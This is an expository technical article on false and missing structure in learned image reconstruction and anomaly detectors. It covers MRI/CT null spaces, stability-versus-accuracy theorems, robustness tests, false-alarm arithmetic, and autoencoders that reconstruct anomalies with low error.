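# Hallucinated structures and instability in learned anomaly detectors and monitors

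## What a learned monitor computes and how it can be wrong

A learned monitor is a trained model that watches an input, a machine or another model and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. Banks run such models on card payments, manufacturers on photographs of finished products, and hospitals on medical scans. Most of the methods come from anomaly detection. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor placed around another trained model as a fault-tolerance mechanism, which follows that model's inputs, behaviour and outputs while the system runs and can trigger a safe response when the model fails.

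A monitor may misclassify an input. It may also classify an input correctly, then reverse that classification after a change to the input that a person would not notice or consider important.

### From measurement to alarm

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of a brain produces a list of numbers, g, from which a picture must be reconstructed. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) writes these numbers as g = Hθ + n, where θ is the picture the radiologist wants, H is a matrix that describes the scanner, and n is noise. Hospitals can shorten a scan by recording fewer numbers, but then many different pictures fit the same measurements, even without noise. A reconstruction method has to choose one of them using prior knowledge of what such objects look like. Increasingly, that knowledge comes from a neural network that learned it from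 training images. A factory camera doesn't need reconstruction, since its pixels can go straight to the detector.

The detector converts the picture into an internal representation, a list of numbers called features that should keep what matters for the task and drop the rest. It uses these features to compute an anomaly score, a single number that is higher for stranger inputs, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. When the monitored system is itself a model, the detector takes that model's inputs and predictions instead of a scan. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, gives this as the basic architecture.

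Errors in the reconstruction carry through to later stages. Even a good detector will flag a bright spot that the reconstruction added to the image of the brain, and no later stage that works from the image alone can recover a tumour that the reconstruction smoothed away.

### Why detectors learn from normal examples

Most anomaly detectors learn a model of normality from data that are normal, or are assumed to be mostly normal, and treat departures from it as suspect. This is called one-class training. Detectors are seldom trained to distinguish many normal examples from many abnormal ones because, as Ruff and colleagues explain, that approach seldom works. Abnormal examples are scarce (a rare disease) or expensive (the failure of an industrial machine), and in most settings nobody can produce them on demand. Even a large collection would not be enough, because anything that is not normal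 counts as an anomaly, and a new fault may not resemble any recorded one.

Ruff and colleagues write p⁺(x) for the probability density of normal data and define anomalies as all inputs x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small cut-off. A score such as −log p⁺(x) is high for improbable inputs. Nobody knows p⁺ for brains or car parts, so the detector has to estimate either p⁺ or only the boundary of the region where normal data lie. An engineer then picks a level α, the share of normal data that the detector may wrongly flag as anomalous. With α at 1% and 10,000 normal images to calibrate on, the threshold is about the hundredth-highest score.

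In the simplest case, a sensor's normal readings follow the standard bell curve. About 95% of them lie between −1.96 and 1.96, so a detector with α set to 5% raises an alarm for any reading outside that interval. A larger α catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Ruff and colleagues consider a larger α desirable in medical diagnosis, where a missed anomaly has serious consequences, but less so in continuous monitoring, where the volume of data leads to a stream of false alarms.

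One-class training assumes that the training data is all normal and that normal inputs will not change, but both assumptions often fail. The data may contain unnoticed faults, for instance because a machine was already wearing out when engineers collected its "normal" readings, and the learned boundary then expands to include them. Later, new lighting or a recording device from another manufacturer can change every input without anything being wrong.

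Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

- Reconstruction-error detectors train a model, often an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it), to reproduce normal inputs, and they score the difference between an input and its copy; *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, puts the much older method of principal component analysis in the same family.
- Distance and density detectors compare an input's features with those of normal examples and score how far away it lies, or how sparsely normal examples populate its surroundings.
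- Confidence detectors take the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its known classes and treat a low maximum as suspicious, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.
- Monitors that read another model's internals record its typical activations, often while its predictions are correct, and score how far the present activations depart from them.

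The confidence rule in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) raises an alarm when −maxₖ fₖ(x) > c, where fₖ(x) is the probability for class k and c is the threshold. With c = −0.7, the rule raises an alarm for an image whose highest class probability is 0.5 but not for one whose highest is 0.9.

### False structure and missing structure

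A hallucinated structure is a feature that appears in a model's output but is not in the observed object. The output may be a reconstructed image or an anomaly map, which marks the parts of an input that a detector scores as abnormal. A missed structure is a real feature that the model removes from its output or fails to flag.

"Hallucination" here means false structure in a signal or image. For language models, the word covers text that contradicts known facts or departs from the instructions and context, as Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) note in *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging*. They also report that imaging researchers have no agreed definition. Some count only added tissue, while others also count removals, such as a lesion replaced by healthy-looking tissue. Some require the false content to look realistic, and some include artefacts of conventional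 algorithms. Xia and colleagues limit the term to realistic additions and class an erased lesion as a general error. An erased lesion may well be worse for a patient than a false addition, which is a good reason to name it separately rather than group it with other errors.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) reserves the term "hallucination" for content that the reconstruction procedure introduces or strongly amplifies, that looks meaningful, and that the measurements do not justify. It excludes blur, missing texture and small pixel deviations, which are ordinary losses of quality. Some hallucinations are recognizable from the image alone, but others look entirely reasonable and can be identified only by comparing the image with the true object.

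*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable definition of hallucination. Let x be the true image and d a detail that x lacks, such that x + d would also be a realistic image. A reconstruction method hallucinates d at size η if, for a whole set of noise patterns, its reconstructions from measurements of x lie within η of x + d and at least η away from x, and for at least one of those patterns it returns exactly x + d. Whether a detail meets this definition depends heavily on how distance is measured. A small false lesion barely changes the average pixel error over a whole brain image, so Iagaru and colleagues propose measures that concentrate on a region of interest. They reproduce a clinical example in which accelerated MRI scans of two patients showed less noise than the standard scans, but also new spots in the temporal lobes that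 could pass for disease. Other scans from the same examinations confirmed that these spots were not lesions.

### Small changes in the input

A method is unstable if a small change in its input can cause a large change in its output. For image reconstruction, Bhadra and colleagues use the bound ‖θ̂₁ − θ̂₂‖₂ ≤ α‖g₁ − g₂‖₂. Here g₁ and g₂ are two nearby measurements, perhaps of the same patient with different noise, θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ are the images computed from them, and α (unrelated to the alarm level above) is the largest factor by which the method can magnify the difference. The method is stable if α stays below a chosen tolerance. The scanner can make this hard to achieve. If it weakens some pattern in the object to a hundredth of its strength, a direct inversion must amplify that pattern a hundredfold, along with the noise.

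*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) credits Gottschling and colleagues with observing that unstable reconstruction may yield false positives as well as false negatives for features such as tumours. A stable method can also be wrong, since a program that returned the same healthy brain for every patient would be perfectly stable. Iagaru and colleagues prove that when several realistic images fit the measurements, a method that is too stable must hallucinate some detail.

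A detector's final output is yes or no, and a tiny change in the input can flip it for two reasons. The score may change sharply, which is a defect of the learned function, or it may barely change but cross the threshold because it was already close. The second happens with any rule that has a sharp cut-off. The bell-curve detector, for example, accepts a reading of 1.95 and rejects 1.97.

A test for instability must specify what counts as a small change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the test allows, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every pixel in a 256 × 256 greyscale image with brightness values from 0 to 255 changes by 2 levels, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 2 and an ℓ2 norm of 512. Turning four black pixels white gives almost the same ℓ2 norm,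 510, but an ℓ∞ norm of 255. A budget therefore means little without the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is the change within the budget that harms the detector most. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the altered input as x + δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p names the norm. An attacker who wants an anomaly to pass looks for the δ that lowers its score most, while one who wants false alarms raises the scores of normal inputs. Both can follow the gradient of the score, which shows how each pixel affects it. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish these attacks from attacks on the classifier that a detector protects, which must change the classifier's answer, whether or not the detector reacts. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a verdict.

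Ordinary shifts arise unintentionally, from a new scanner, different lighting or sensor noise, and need not stay within any perturbation budget. An overall rise in brightness of 20 levels is ten times the ℓ∞ change in the example above, yet it would hardly matter to someone looking at the picture. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is any input unlike those drawn from the training distribution. It may show a familiar object whose appearance such a shift has changed, or a kind of object that was absent from training. If a detector flags both with the same score, its operators cannot tell from the score which has happened.

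### Clean errors and errors that a change causes

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two ways of being wrong with an equation:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong without any change to them. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that some change within ε would move across the decision boundary. Their sum, the robust error, is the share of inputs on which an adversary limited to such changes can get a wrong answer. The equation applies to two-class classifiers, such as a detector with a threshold. Suppose a monitor misjudges 20 of 1,000 clean frames and would misjudge another 130 after some permitted change. A test on clean frames would measure only its natural error of 2%, but its boundary error is 13% and its robust error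 is 15%.

Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly along a line, with the correct label switching at intervals of length ε. The most accurate classifier makes no natural errors, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no perturbation changes its answer, so its robust error is only 50%. The example is artificial, but it shows why a stability figure means little without the natural error.

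### Counting false alarms

The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that trigger an alarm, and it depends on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six anomaly-normal pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

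An operator cannot tell from an AUROC close to 1 how many false alarms a monitor will raise at the threshold in use, and a false-positive rate that sounds low may still be far too high. A camera monitor that judges 10 frames a second judges 36,000 an hour. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises 360 false alarms an hour on normal frames, or one every ten seconds on average. If ten further frames show a real fault and the monitor catches all ten, fewer than 3% of the alarms are genuine. One false alarm an hour would require a false-positive rate of about 0.003%. Consecutive frames look alike, so in practice the alarms would arrive in bursts, but the hourly average would be the same. Besides trying operators' patience, false alarms make the monitored system less available. Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a system that locates runways in images from landing aircraft. They count every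 safe image that a monitor rejects as a loss of availability, and conclude that false alarms often offset substantial gains in safety.

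## False and erased detail in images reconstructed from sensor data

When a scan is shortened, the reconstruction method has to supply part of the picture, and it may add false tissue or omit real tissue. Without noise, the earlier scanner equation becomes y = Ax, where x is the true picture as a list of N pixel values, y is the list of m numbers the scanner records, and A is the scanner's matrix (written H earlier). Recovering x from y is an inverse problem, and it has fewer equations than unknowns if m is smaller than N.

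### What the measurements leave open

The null space of A is the set of changes to the object that leave its measurements unchanged, or every z with Az = 0. Adding such a z to a picture that fits the scan produces another picture that fits equally well. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values. If a scan records a third as many numbers, the null space contains more than 43,000 independent patterns that the scan cannot detect.

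Classical methods fill this gap with an explicit assumption. Compressed sensing assumes sparsity, meaning that a few numbers are enough to describe the picture. Suppose a scanner records x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, and only one of the three values differs from zero. Readings of (5, 0) can then come only from x₁ = 5, and readings of (5, 5) only from x₃ = 5. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1), and two objects with a single nonzero value each can never differ by such a pattern. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, give the kind of guarantee that follows from sparsity:

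‖x − Rec(y)‖₂ ≤ C·η

Here Rec is the reconstruction method, η is the size of the noise and C is a small constant. A neural network replaces the explicit assumption with the regularities in its training images, and has no such guarantee.

Suppose a scanner records an object with two values, (x₁, x₂), as the single number y = x₁ + 0.01·x₂, and a network reconstructs the object from y. If the network recovers both the blank object (0, 0) and the object (0, 1) exactly, its output must change by 1 when the measurement changes from 0 to 0.01. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs, is therefore at least 100. Noise that adds 0.01 to a scan of the blank object makes the network return (0, 1), a hallucinated structure of size 1, and noise that subtracts 0.01 from a scan of (0, 1) makes the real feature disappear. The network can also be wrong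 without noise. The object (0.01, 0) also has the measurement 0.01, so the network reconstructs it as (0, 1).

A more conservative method could return the image with the smallest norm that fits the measurement y, roughly (y, 0.01·y). Its Lipschitz constant is just below 1, so it does not magnify changes in the measurement. But it reconstructs (0, 1) as about (0.01, 0.0001), which erases the feature.

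### Stability tests on six networks

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) ran three tests on six networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT, which reconstructs a picture from X-rays).

One was a search for tiny perturbations. For a network f and a picture x, the search looks for a change r that makes

½‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

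as large as possible. The first term grows with the damage to the reconstruction, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance. The search starts from a random r and follows the gradient uphill. It finds a local maximum, so a still worse perturbation may exist. For another test, Antun and colleagues inserted small but clearly visible details into the picture, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether they survived reconstruction. Finally, they changed the number of samples that the scanner records, which ought to improve the picture when it rises.

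| Network | Scan and sampling | Training images | Tiny perturbations | Inserted details | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | Brains, with noise added to the measurements | Noise-like artefacts; an inserted heart symbol disappears | Recovered | Design does not allow it |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | Hearts | Picture becomes almost unrecognisable | Recovered | Better picture |
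| MRI-VN | MRI with 15 coils, 15% | Knees | Substantial misleading artefacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | Brains | Not in the main article | Heavily blurred | Worse picture |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | Medical scans | Severe artefacts, but less unstable than the three MRI networks above | Not in the main article | Worse picture |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | Ellipses only | Not in the main article | All lost | Steepest decline |

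The smallest perturbation for Deep MRI was more dangerous than the largest. A clinician would immediately reject the picture produced by the largest, but the smallest was invisible in the input and produced a wrong picture that was hard to dismiss as unphysical. AUTOMAP's errors looked like ordinary MRI noise, so a radiologist might accept a picture from which a real detail had vanished.

Resistance to tiny perturbations and the ability to keep small details were separate properties. Deep MRI preserved symbols and letters that were absent from its training images, even at 25% sampling, but it was among the networks that tiny perturbations damaged most. Ell 50 lost every inserted detail, which is perhaps less surprising because its training images contained only ellipses.

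The sampling results matter because operators can change the sampling ratio. Philips MRI machines, for example, let the user choose a different ratio for every scan. If a network trained at 25% sampling gives a worse picture at 35%, a hospital needs another network for that setting. Antun and colleagues estimate that covering the combinations in use could take hundreds of networks.

Antun and colleagues also applied the perturbations to established compressed-sensing methods, whose images hardly changed. They concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable reconstruction. They acknowledged, however, that six networks are too few to show that every design is unstable, and that harmful perturbations may be rare in practice. Searching for the most damaging perturbations can show that harmful ones exist, but not how often a scanner would produce them.

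### Why accuracy can force an error

Antun and his co-author Anders Hansen later looked for a mathematical cause. *The Troublesome Kernel* (2025; first version 2020) traces hallucination and instability to the null space, also called the kernel. Its results apply to any reconstruction method, with or without a neural network.

The central argument concerns a method Ψ that reconstructs two pictures, x and x′, almost perfectly, although the scanner hardly distinguishes them:

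‖Ψ(Ax) − x‖ ≤ η, ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖ ≤ η and ‖A(x − x′)‖ ≤ η

The two outputs lie at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, while the two inputs differ by at most η. The Lipschitz constant of Ψ is therefore at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

In the single-measurement example, x = (0, 0), x′ = (0, 1) and η = 0.01, which gives a lower bound of 98. The bound was 100 when the network had to recover both objects exactly, so allowing a small error lowers the bound only slightly.

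The same conditions produce both false and missing structure. Suppose noise equal to A(x′ − x), whose size is at most η, enters a scan of x. The measurements are then the same as those of x′, so the method returns x′ to within η. Any feature that x′ has and x lacks appears in the picture of x. If the opposite noise enters a scan of x′, the method returns x and the feature is missing.

Each harmful perturbation that a search finds is surrounded by a ball of others, because an ordinary neural network is a continuous function and sufficiently close perturbations have almost the same effect. Random noise therefore has some chance of landing inside the ball. Continuity alone does not determine that chance, which may be minute if the ball is small. *The Troublesome Kernel* makes the stronger claim that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not rare events. Iagaru and colleagues,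 who build on its revised version, report that its theorems prove that a method hallucinates with high probability when it is too accurate on particular pictures.

False detail is common in the small example. The network that returns (0, 100·y) recovers both (0, 0) and (0, 1) exactly, but if the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.01, the second value comes out above 0.5 in about 31% of scans of the blank object.

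Excessive accuracy on one image can also be enough to cause false detail. Suppose a method reconstructs an image of a brain with a lesion almost perfectly for a set of noise patterns, and the lesion changes the measurements by less than the noise does. A healthy but otherwise identical brain can then produce the same measurements, and the method adds the lesion to its image. Iagaru and colleagues call this error "detail transfer".

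Standard training may encourage such errors, according to *The Troublesome Kernel*, and the example suggests how. If the training set contains noiseless scans of (0, 0) and (0, 1), the training error reaches zero only when the network magnifies the difference between them a hundredfold. This magnification makes the network accurate on those two scans but also makes it unstable.

### Whether trained networks are less stable than classical methods

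Genzel and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about trained networks. They start from a difference between classification and reconstruction. A classifier's answer changes abruptly at a decision boundary, so some inputs near the boundary will always be sensitive to small changes. Reconstruction has no such boundary, and stable, accurate algorithms already exist for many inverse problems. Antun and colleagues had noticed the same difference and called the instability of trained networks paradoxical.

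To test whether the instability is general, Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks, using over two years of GPU time. The tasks ranged from artificial signals and simple test images to real MRI data. Some networks cleaned up a conventional reconstruction, while others learned to produce the image directly from the measurements. Another design alternated between a clean-up network and a step that made the image more consistent with the measurements.

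For each method, Genzel and colleagues searched for the noise e that maximises

‖Rec(Ax + e) − x‖₂ subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η

and kept the worst result from several random starts. The budget η applies directly to the measurements. They ran the same search against total-variation minimisation, a classical method with proven stability under suitable conditions. Among all pictures that fit the measurements to within η, it selects the one with the smallest sum of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels.

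In every task, at least some of the networks were as robust to worst-case noise as total variation. All of them performed well under random noise and outperformed total variation at medium and high noise levels, although total variation could give exact reconstructions when there was no noise. The comparison favored total variation, because it was given the value of η for each test and could adjust to it.

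Worst-case noise did more damage than random noise of the same size, both for networks and for total variation. Geometry explains at least part of the difference. Random noise across m measurements is spread over m directions, so its component along any one harmful direction is typically 1/√m of its length, or 1% for 10,000 measurements. An optimised perturbation can lie entirely along the harmful direction.

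Genzel and colleagues object that Antun and colleagues computed perturbations against the networks and then reused them on the classical methods, without testing those methods against perturbations designed for them. They also object that the tests presented pictures rather than measuring how error grows with noise. Genzel and colleagues suspect that the networks learned from noiseless data, a practice known as an "inverse crime". They found that such training can cause instability at higher noise levels and that adding random noise to the training measurements, called jittering, is an effective remedy.

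A lack of noise in the training data does not explain every instability. Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP was unstable even though it was trained on noisy measurements. The noise could have been the wrong strength, or the network's design could be responsible. Genzel and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiments exactly, and they say they do not claim that every network is stable.

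Jittering discourages extreme magnification because a rule that magnifies the measurements also magnifies their noise, which raises its training error. Suppose half the training objects are (0, 0) and half are (0, 1), and the noise in the measurements has a standard deviation of 0.01. The straight-line rule with the smallest average squared error for the second value then magnifies the measurement by 20 instead of 100. Noise of 0.01 moves its output by 0.2, so the rule is much more stable. However, it returns 0.4 instead of 0 for a clean scan of the blank object, which is a faint hallucination, and 0.6 instead of 1 for a clean scan of the object with the feature.

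*Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) reports a similar divide, in which networks can be very robust relative to the noise when it is strong but often fail to reach high accuracy with even very little noise. This partly reconciles the two sides, because a network that aims for accuracy close to the noise level can be as stable as a classical method, while one that reproduces finer details than the measurements support has to magnify small differences in them.

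The experiments by Genzel and colleagues are good evidence that learned reconstruction is not generally less stable than classical reconstruction, but they do not rule out hallucination by a stable method.

### Limits that no method can avoid

The unavoidable error depends on how different two pictures can be while producing the same measurement. Iagaru and colleagues consider a set of realistic pictures and noise of size less than ε. The worst-case kernel size is the largest distance between two pictures in the set that can produce the same measurement y once noise is added. A method that returns one picture for that y has an error of at least half this distance on at least one of the two. Half the worst-case kernel size is therefore a lower bound on the worst error of any method.

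Suppose (0, 0) and (0, 1) are the only realistic objects in the small example and noise can reach 0.006. A measurement of 0.005 could have come from either. A method that returns (0, 0) erases a real feature whenever the object was (0, 1), and a method that returns (0, 1) adds a false one whenever the object was (0, 0). Returning (0, 0.5) would halve the worst error, but (0, 0.5) is not a realistic object.

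Many reconstruction methods enforce data consistency, which means that simulating a scan of the reconstructed picture gives the original measurements to within the noise. Genzel and colleagues found that a step promoting consistency can improve both accuracy and robustness. It also limits what a method can invent. If a consistent method adds a detail d to x, both x and x + d must fit the same measurement to within ε. For a linear scanner, it follows that

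‖Ad‖ ≤ 2ε

A large lesion that strongly affects the measurements cannot pass this test unless it is there. A lesion that barely affects them can.

Consistency with the measurement does not prevent such weakly measured details from appearing. For a given measurement, let D be the largest distance between two realistic pictures that fit it. Suppose a method always returns realistic, consistent pictures, and its answers for that measurement lie close together. Iagaru and colleagues prove that such a method hallucinates details at any chosen size below D/2. They prove the same for methods that are too stable, even if their pictures are not consistent. A "detail" in these theorems can also be something removed from the picture, so the results cover missed structure too.

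They point out that jittering therefore offers no protection against hallucination, because it can make a method stable enough for the theorem to apply. Training with noise may still help by making the method less accurate, since excessive accuracy on one picture transfers its details to another. In the jittering example, the outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 avoid a full-strength error in this way, by not fully reproducing either object.

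The theorem about consistent methods also covers diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and can return a different picture each time for the same scan. The theorem applies to such a model unless its pictures differ enough to reflect the uncertainty left by the measurements. A hospital that keeps only one picture loses the protection that this variation provides. Variation among the pictures can serve as a warning, but Iagaru and colleagues caution that it may be misleading if the model produces unrealistic pictures, because a hallucination could then appear in all of them and look certain.

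Better training cannot remove a limit that comes from the scanner, the noise and the range of possible objects. Reducing that limit requires changing the measurement problem, for instance by taking more measurements or lowering the noise. *The Troublesome Kernel* finds that balancing accuracy against stability is generally difficult and that, for certain problems, it may be impossible to construct an optimal reconstruction method. A proof that a good network exists therefore does not provide a way to train one.

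### What a detector receives

The quality of a reconstructed image is a poor guide to whether a detector can rely on it. The two patients with false spots in the temporal lobes, described earlier, come from a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned reconstruction method for MRI. According to figures quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, the accelerated scans had good or fair image quality in 94.5% of cases and matched or exceeded the quality of the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were harder to delineate. Because the study compared accelerated scans with standard ones, the shorter acquisition may account for some of the artefacts, and most of them may not have looked like disease. A detector trained on standard scans would still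 encounter these artefacts in most accelerated sequences.

Suppose a detector in the small example uses the second value of the picture as its anomaly score and raises an alarm above 0.5. On the true objects, (0, 0) and (0, 1), it makes no mistakes, and its AUROC is 1. When the pictures come from the network that returns (0, 100·y) and the noise has standard deviation 0.01, the detector's false-positive rate is about 31%, it misses about 31% of the real features, and its AUROC falls to about 0.76.

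Replacing that network with the more stable rule that jittering produced leaves every alarm and every miss unchanged. The scores bunch together between the two objects, but they keep the same order and cross 0.5 at exactly the same measurement. The stabilised image is less misleading to a person, who can see that the feature is faint, but a detector with a fixed threshold discards that information.

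A stability test on the detector alone would not reveal the problem. Changing each pixel of the true objects by 0.01 leaves the scores far from the threshold, so the detector appears robust. But a change of 0.01 in the measurement can flip the classification, because the reconstruction magnifies the change before it reaches the detector. The product of the two stages' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound for the whole system, so a reconstruction with a constant of 100 and a detector with a constant of 2 could together magnify a disturbance up to 200 times. A perturbation budget for such a system should therefore apply to the raw measurements.

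Comparing the picture with those measurements catches some false structure, but a false detail d with ‖Ad‖ ≤ 2ε can go undetected. Checking whether such a detail is real requires measurements that respond to it more strongly, such as the other scans in the clinical example. A detector that receives only the accelerated picture lacks these additional measurements.

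## Detectors that compare an input with its reconstruction

A reconstruction-error detector makes a copy of its input, which may be a finished image or a set of sensor readings, and scores the difference between the input and the copy. If the copy reproduces an anomaly faithfully, the difference vanishes and the detector misses the anomaly. The anomaly map can also show a structure that is not there, because the copy got a normal part of the input wrong.

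### From input to score

The usual network for this task is the autoencoder. Its encoder E turns an input x into a short list of numbers z, called the code, and its decoder D turns the code back into something of the same size as the input:

x̂ = D(E(x)) = D(z)

The set of possible codes is the latent space. *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders* (Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues, 2018) used this design to find flaws in woven fabrics and nanofibrous materials. The network takes greyscale images of 128 × 128 pixels, or 16,384 numbers. The code must be far shorter, or the network could copy its input.

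Training adjusts both parts to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂ on defect-free images. During inspection, the squared differences at each pixel form a residual map that shows where x̂ differs from x. Their average can serve as the score for the whole image.

The method assumes that anomalies reconstruct badly. A decoder trained only on clean fabric should replace a scratch with clean fabric, so that the scratch stands out in the residual map. Training does not enforce this, because the training error only penalises poor reconstruction of normal images, and a model that also reproduces scratches accurately incurs no penalty.

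### Points with zero error far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show how badly the assumption can fail, starting with principal component analysis. This method finds the d perpendicular directions along which the normal data vary most and reconstructs every input from its position along those directions alone. If the columns of a matrix V are unit vectors along these directions, the reconstruction of an input x, written as a row vector, is xVVᵀ.

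Take any point a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The reconstruction equals the input, so the error is zero. The numbers in c can be arbitrarily large, so a can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

Suppose two sensors on a machine normally agree, with readings between 0 and 1. The encoder can then reduce each pair of readings to its average, and the decoder can return that average twice. The anomaly score is the mean squared error between the input and its reconstruction. If the sensors read 0.6 and 0.4, the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) and the score is 0.01. If both read 100, the reconstruction is (100, 100) and the score is 0. A detector with a threshold of 0.005 would raise an alarm for the slight disagreement but not for readings a hundred times the normal maximum.

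A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add, has the same defect. At its best fit, it reconstructs inputs from the same directions as principal component analysis, so the same proof applies.

### Extrapolation and interpolation in non-linear networks

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders that compress each two-dimensional data point to one number. They drew 100 points from each cluster or curve and mapped the reconstruction error over the surrounding plane.

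With a single cluster, they found a region well outside the data where reconstruction was nearly perfect, with lower error than in much of the area occupied by the normal points. Data along a curve gave even larger regions. Their explanation is that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network is linear there and the argument for linear autoencoders applies again. The network therefore extrapolates the pattern of the normal data past the point where the data stop.

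Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very large or very small inputs, mostly avoided this problem. A sigmoid network trained on one cluster reconstructed points well near the cluster and badly elsewhere. When trained on two clusters, however, it also had low reconstruction error in a band between them, where there were no normal points. The ReLU network interpolated between the clusters in the same way. Replacing ReLU with sigmoid units would therefore not fully solve the problem, and it makes deep networks harder to train.

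Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on MNIST handwritten digits. Because the code was so short, they could chart the latent space. They decoded each point on a grid into an image, passed that image through the network again, and recorded the reconstruction error. A low error means that the encoder maps the decoded image back to roughly the code it came from.

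In a network trained on 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, a region outside the codes for those digits had low reconstruction error. An image decoded from this region had some features of the training digits but resembled none of them, and its error was 0.014. The best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47, about 600 times as much, so no threshold could have flagged the false digit without also flagging every training image. A network trained on 0 and 1 interpolated between them, reconstructing a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the training images had errors of at least 1.61.

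Some generalisation is desirable. For example, another low-error region in the second network corresponded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which an operator would want the detector to accept. The failures appeared in only some trained networks, depending on the choice of normal digits and the random seed. Some low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Two networks with the same design and data may therefore miss different anomalies, and a developer who has only normal data cannot tell which ones.

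Bouman and Heskes constructed their false digits by searching for them, so the experiment does not show how often a real anomaly would fall into such a region. The per-digit results below, which use real digits, give some idea of how often this happens.

### False residuals

The opposite error occurs when the autoencoder reproduces normal parts of the input slightly wrong. Suppose an image has a sharp edge between a dark area at 0.1 and a bright one at 0.9, and the autoencoder reproduces the edge one pixel too far to the left. Each pixel along the edge is then off by 0.8, a squared error of 0.64. A real stain that differs from its surroundings by 0.2 gives a squared error of at most 0.04 per pixel, even if the autoencoder removes it perfectly. An edge 50 pixels long therefore adds as much to the total error as a stain of 800 pixels. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the edge will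 also miss the stain.

Bergmann and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a checkerboard with grey strokes and dots drawn over it. The autoencoder removed the strokes and dots as intended, but the residual map gave too much weight to small inaccuracies at the edges of the squares. More elaborate autoencoders did not solve the problem because they still compared the input with its reconstruction one pixel at a time.

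They replaced the pixel comparison with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches p and q:

SSIM = (2μₚμ_q + c₁)(2σₚ_q + c₂) / ((μₚ² + μ_q² + c₁)(σₚ² + σ_q² + c₂))

Here μ is the mean brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance, σ_pq is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.03 are constants that prevent division by very small numbers. Identical patches score 1. If the pixels of a weave alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, a copy that is uniformly brighter by 0.2 and a copy with the light and dark pixels swapped both have a squared error of 0.04 at every pixel. The brighter copy has an SSIM of about 0.95 and the swapped copy about 0.2, so SSIM distinguishes a change of pattern from a change of brightness.

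On the fabrics and nanofibres, this substitution sometimes made detection satisfactory where it had failed completely. It probably works less well on very fine regular textures, because shifting the weave in the example by one pixel also swaps its light and dark pixels.

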